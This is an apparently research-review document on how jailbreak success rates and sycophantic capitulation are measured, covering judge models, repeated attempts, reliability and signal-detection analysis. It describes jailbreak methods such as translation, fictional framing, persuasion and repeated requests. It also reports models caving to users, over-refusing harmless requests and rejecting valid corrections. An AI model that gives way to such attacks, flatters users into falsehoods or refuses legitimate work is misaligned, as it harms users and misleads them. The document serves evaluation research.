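A rise in the rate of giving way from 5% to 25% and a rise from 40% to 60% are both 20 percentage points, but the first is a change of 1.85 in log-odds and the second only 0.81. Percentage points show how many more failures users would encounter. Log-odds are usually better for comparing the strength of pressure on models that start from different rates, because they account for the limits at 0% and 100%.

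The choice of scale changes how two results already discussed compare. Persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points in Meincke and colleagues' drug study, about twice the increase in the unsafe rate that attacks caused in Maple and colleagues' benchmark. In log-odds, the two increases are nearly equal (0.66 and 0.61).

### The judge can decide which attack wins

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) how much an attack success rate depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with the same 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. The table gives the success rates of three of the attacks, pooled over the models.

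| Attack | No refusal phrase in the reply (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Judge model with a rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rubric asks for more. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5:

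score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if not, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks by keyword matching and last by the rubric, mainly, it seems, because the models often misunderstood the task. In 31 of 50 replies that Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand, the model had only translated the request back into English.

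Persuasion was the most successful attack by the rubric. This result is tentative because the judge model had also written the persuasive prompts, and nobody had systematically checked its scores against human labels. But the scoring method mattered less for comparing models than the table suggests. All three methods ranked Vicuna 7B as the most susceptible to persuasion, followed by Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 7B. Three models are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same when the judge changes.

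Rankings can easily change if a judge makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as:

measured rate = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. If the judge detects 90% of one model's harmful replies but wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the other model, its measured rate is 46%. The measured rates then differ by 14 points even though the true rates are the same.

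*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. In its sample of 6,642 replies that one automated judge had scored as harmful, human labellers found only 1,437 to be harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. This result overstates how badly judges do in ordinary use, because the selection excluded the many plain refusals that a judge recognises easily. But a comparison of attacks depends on the replies that were included.

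Simple text matching can make a model look too easy to jailbreak, but on factual questions it tends to make a model look too firm. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small models trivia questions and then objected to their answers. Checking whether the final reply contained the correct answer understated capitulation by about 18 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24 in Llama 3.2 1B. If the correct answer is Mars, a reply that says "Venus, not Mars" passes this check because it still mentions Mars.

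### More attempts and longer conversations

Attack success rates also depend on how many chances the attacker gets. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because another team had compared the best of 392 responses from one attack with a single response from a rival attack. The reported rates of 89% and 31% are little evidence of which attack is better.

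Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reverse when they changed how many responses each attack could use. An attack that repeatedly reworded the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses, while the fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with one. When each could use at most five, rewording fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The change also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

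Repeating a request can be enough to make an attack succeed. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when asked once. When Nguyen and colleagues asked each one 100 times without changing a word, half of them succeeded at least once by the rubric's criteria, or 42% according to a rough check by hand. But repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a model that always replies safely has a 63% chance of at least one apparent failure on each request asked 100 times.

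In capitulation tests, a longer argument is the equivalent of extra attempts. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a stubborn, mistaken user who wrote a new challenge to each reply, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions assumed something false, and another set assumed a stereotype. The tested model was counted as collapsing if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as generally true.

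| Model | False claim, within 5 turns (%) | False claim, within 25 turns (%) | Stereotype, within 5 turns (%) | Stereotype, within 25 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

These rates are far above the near-zero rate of yielding on easy facts in Yang and colleagues' shorter test. The tests differ in both the questions and the pressure applied. When Tang and colleagues used fixed scripts on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20% of its conversations about false claims collapsed within five turns, compared with 50% when the user adapted to its replies. A jailbreak test with an adaptive attacker is therefore hard to compare with a factual test that uses scripted objections.

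The four models ranked in the same order at both lengths and on both sets of questions. If the rankings on stereotypes and false claims were unrelated, they would match exactly one time in 24. This gives some support to the idea that models differ in general firmness, although endorsing a stereotype is not the same as providing harmful help. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which may have affected its own rank.

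Tang and colleagues' collapse rates include questions on which the model never stated the correct position. These made up at most 8% of the false-claim set for the commercial models, but 37% for the small open model OLMo 3 7B Instruct. OLMo's published collapse rate within five turns is 57%, but counting only the questions it first got right gives a flip rate of 32% (20 of 63). The same change lowers GPT-5.6 Terra's rate only from 25% to 23%, so most of the gap between the two models came from questions they didn't get right at the start.

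A collapse rate also depends on when a conversation stops. Tang and colleagues ended each conversation at the first collapse, so a model could not recover. Tan and colleagues recorded the answer after the third turn, which allows for recovery. This can make a big difference. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always took back its endorsements of wrong solutions to equations.

Even with the same number of turns, the wording of an objection can change which model looks more sycophantic. After a bare "Are you sure?", Aamir and Bin Adil's Qwen model switched to a wrong answer on 49.7% of the questions it had got right, and their Llama model on 37.8%. When the user said the answer was upsetting, the rates were 37.7% for Qwen and 52.4% for Llama.

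The two kinds of test also apply pressure at different times. Capitulation tests apply it after the model has answered, while jailbreak tests usually apply it in the first message, before the model has a position to abandon. A model might resist pressure in the first message but give in when the user objects to its answer, or the reverse.

### What counts as caving

A model can drop its answer without adopting another, and Aamir and Bin Adil counted this separately from a flip to a wrong answer. Qwen and Llama flipped at similar rates, 41.8% and 43.1%, but Llama also dropped its answer without choosing a new one in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. Adding the two kinds of failure together would make Llama look about eight points less firm, although most of that difference comes from answers it dropped without replacing.

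Refusals can weaken in a similar way, when a model stops refusing but provides nothing useful. Maple and colleagues separately rate whether each response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the top rating on either scale, so their attack success rate includes some replies that approve of harm without helping. A flip to the user's wrong answer most resembles usable harmful help, while a dropped answer most resembles a vague reply that no longer refuses. Comparing flips with every reply that isn't a refusal would mix usable help with vague replies.

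Tang and colleagues' measure misses some failures for the opposite reason. It does not count a model as collapsed if the model advises a traveller to behave as if everyone in a country were a thief but never states the stereotype as true. Such advice could do more harm than stating the stereotype. The researchers recorded discriminatory advice separately, so the collapse rate alone does not show it.

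A flip rate also combines cases where a model switches because it is uncertain with cases where it switches despite having a settled answer. In Guo and colleagues' test on business questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the user's suggestion 20.4% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 14.5%. But on questions that each model had answered the same way every time, the rates were almost identical (13.9% and 14.1%). GPT-5.4 was uncertain more often, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in the overall rates.

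Tang and colleagues looked for the correct position in the written reasoning that some models produce before replying. They found it in 50% to 89% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and type of question. They take this as evidence that the model was choosing to please the user. It counts against the idea that models collapse because they have lost track of the answer. But the model had usually stated the correct position earlier in the conversation, so its reasoning might repeat that position without showing how confident the model still was.

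For harmful requests, researchers likewise need to know whether the model recognised the harm, because a model that misreads a disguised request is not giving way to please anyone. They could check by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether the request is harmful.

### How repeatable the scores are

Reliability is how closely a measurement agrees with itself when repeated with different items, samples or judges. One way to estimate it is to split a test's questions into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Since the full test is twice as long as either half, its reliability is higher than that correlation:

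reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If the halves have a correlation of 0.54, the full test has a reliability of 0.70. Unreliable scores make a correlation between two tests look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose flip rates and attack success rates have a true correlation of 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.42, or 0.39. Detecting it with the usual 80% power would take about 50 independent models, compared with about 20 for a correlation of 0.6. A weak correlation between two noisy benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that the behaviours are separate.

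The formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same judge grades both tests and is too lenient towards one model's style, its errors will shift both of that model's scores in the same direction. This can make the correlation look stronger, as the shared format probably did in DuET-PD.

Reliability is a particular problem for tests of easy facts, because current models hardly differ on them. Suppose several models have true flip rates of around 1.3%, and researchers test each model on 200 questions. Chance gives each measured rate a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the true rates also have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, only half the variance in the scores comes from real differences between models, so the reliability is 0.5. Harder questions produce larger differences between models, but the scores then also reflect differences in knowledge.

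Training also adds chance variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took small models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in random seed. They then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models, which they tested on more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts with 20 responses to each.

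For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt got past a refusal, and corrected the result for unreliability. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

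Chance affected overall susceptibility as well as which prompts worked. The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the models had at most a billion parameters. Released models differ far more in their safety training, so chance probably explains less of the variation among them.

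A user choosing between two released models can treat the effects of a lucky training run as real, since they will use the model that run produced. But those effects are noise for a claim that a certain kind of training causes both sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility. This noise is a particular concern for experiments with a single training seed, such as Wang and colleagues'.

### Willingness to switch and the ability to tell when to switch

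A model can get a perfect flip rate by never changing its answer, or a perfect attack success rate by refusing everything, without being much use. To find out whether a model changes its answers and complies with requests at the right times, researchers need to pair false corrections with valid ones, and harmful requests with harmless ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that a flip rate combines. Sensitivity is how well the model distinguishes valid corrections from false ones. The criterion is how much it takes to make the model switch at all:

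sensitivity = z(valid corrections accepted) − z(false corrections accepted)

criterion = −½ × (z(valid corrections accepted) + z(false corrections accepted))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the model accepts valid and false corrections equally often. The criterion is negative if the model switches readily and positive if it tends to keep its answers.

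Tan and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B show the difference. On facts, GPT-4o accepted 85.3% of valid corrections and 51.1% of false ones, which convert to z-scores of 1.05 and 0.03. Its sensitivity is 1.05 − 0.03 = 1.02, and its criterion is −½ × (1.05 + 0.03) = −0.54.

| Model and type of question | Valid corrections accepted (%) | False corrections accepted (%) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
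|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, facts | 85.3 | 51.1 | 1.02 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 98.7 | 96.7 | 0.41 | −2.03 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 26.3 | 12.5 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 71.7 | 94.2 | −1.00 | −1.07 |

On factual questions, the models differed more in criterion (how readily they switched answers) than in sensitivity, and Llama accepted almost anything the user said. On safety questions, GPT-4o's low flip rate came mostly from a general reluctance to switch, since it also rejected nearly three-quarters of valid corrections. Llama's negative sensitivity means users moved it towards unsafe options more easily than towards safe ones.

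These figures are only illustrative, because the valid corrections covered questions each model had first got wrong, while the false ones covered different questions. Llama may have strongly favoured an unsafe option on the safety questions it first got wrong. The calculation is also unstable when rates are near 100%. If Llama had accepted 99.5% of valid corrections on facts instead of 98.7%, its sensitivity would have been 0.74.

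The distinction still helps test the two main views, because a tendency to please should affect the criterion, while knowledge should affect sensitivity. Across the nine models in DuET-PD, the criteria for factual and safety questions correlate at 0.96 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.99) and the sensitivities at 0.63 (−0.06 to 0.91), as calculated from Tan and colleagues' published rates. These correlations suggest that mainly a general readiness to switch carries over between the two subjects, as the single-tendency view predicts. But part of that readiness may be a habit of choosing whichever option the user names in a multiple-choice test, which need not affect refusals.

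Stronger pressure may also change the criterion more than the sensitivity. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark for models that process audio, found that more forceful feedback could make models accept both more false corrections and more valid ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a way to check whether criterion and sensitivity are separate. The researchers asked models to tell AI-written texts from human ones, and changed the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts. Both changes should affect a model's criterion but not its sensitivity. A study of persuasion could include a similar check by telling the model how often the user is right.

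The same calculation can show whether a model with a low attack success rate has learned to recognise harm or just refuses more. Irpan and colleagues' output training made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful requests that came with an attack. Its sensitivity, calculated from those refusal rates, still rose from 1.61 to 2.51, so over-refusal does not explain the whole improvement. However, the harmless requests came without attacks, and Maple and colleagues point out that a model may learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. A fair test would add the same attacks to both kinds of request.

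### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Tan and colleagues' resist-only training nearly stopped Llama from accepting valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem more widely in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They tested four open models. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it was wrong, it received a note with evidence for the correct answer.

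The researchers then trained each model separately on four sets of questions to keep its correct answers under pressure. The training made three of the models yield less on every set, but they also became worse at using evidence on three of the four. In the most striking case, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 points less often on fact-checking questions but corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, yielded on only 17.1% of its correct answers on average before the training, which made it yield more.

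Training on both skills together worked better, and it improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, so the trade-off can be avoided. In the other seven, the two still did not improve together. A developer who tracks only the flip rate could therefore mistake stubbornness for better judgement.

In Ma and colleagues' baseline results, all four models used the evidence less often when it was presented as the user's own view than when it came as a reference note. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average correction rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. This is hard to explain by a simple tendency to agree with the user, which should have led the models to use the evidence at least as often when it was the user's view.

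### A matched test

A fair comparison would test the same models in the same kind of conversation on both tasks. Each model would give its first reply before the user applied any pressure, and the user would then have the same number of turns on both tasks to change that reply. The table shows one possible design.

| Part of the test | Factual questions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The model answers correctly in at least 9 of 10 plain attempts | The model refuses in at least 9 of 10 plain attempts |
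| No-pressure baseline | The user asks the model to restate its answer | The user asks the model to restate its reply |
| Insistence | The user says the answer is wrong | The user says the refusal is wrong |
| Social pressure | Insistence with an appeal, such as disappointment | Insistence with the same appeal |
| Cases where the model should give way | The first answer is wrong and the user is right | The request is harmless and the first reply refuses it |
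| Partial failure | The model drops its answer | The model stops refusing but gives no usable help |
| Full failure | The model adopts the user's wrong answer | The model gives usable harmful help |

Screening with repeated attempts removes most lucky guesses and chance refusals, and the no-pressure baseline accounts for the rest. Comparing insistence with social pressure would show whether an appeal has any effect beyond that of repetition, which the drug study could not show. The researchers should also include hard questions that the model can answer reliably.

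Cases where the model should change its reply are harder to arrange, since current models make few mistakes on questions they know and refuse few harmless requests. The researchers could write the model's first reply themselves. For each question, they would supply the correct answer in one conversation and a wrong one in another, so that valid and false corrections covered the same items. They would pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one and supply a refusal to both. Models may more easily abandon a reply they did not write, so the researchers should use supplied replies on both tasks and repeat part of the test with the model's own.

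The same judge model should grade free-text replies on both tasks, with a separate written standard for each. People would need to label a sample from every model in every condition, including replies that the judge passed as safe, so that researchers could correct for judge errors that favour particular models. The main results should be the average over repeated conversations and the model's position after each turn. The share of items on which the user ever succeeded is also worth reporting separately, as a measure of what a persistent user could achieve.

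For each model, the researchers would calculate the change in log-odds from the no-pressure baseline to each kind of pressure, and the model's sensitivity and criterion on each task. They could then correlate these measures across models, adjusting for capability and developer, and use split halves to estimate how much unreliable measurement had weakened the correlations.

Such a test is feasible. With 100 items of each kind, two tasks, three kinds of follow-up and three repeats, each model would need 3,600 conversations after screening. Thirty models would need 108,000 conversations, fewer than the 126,000 that Meincke and colleagues ran on three models.
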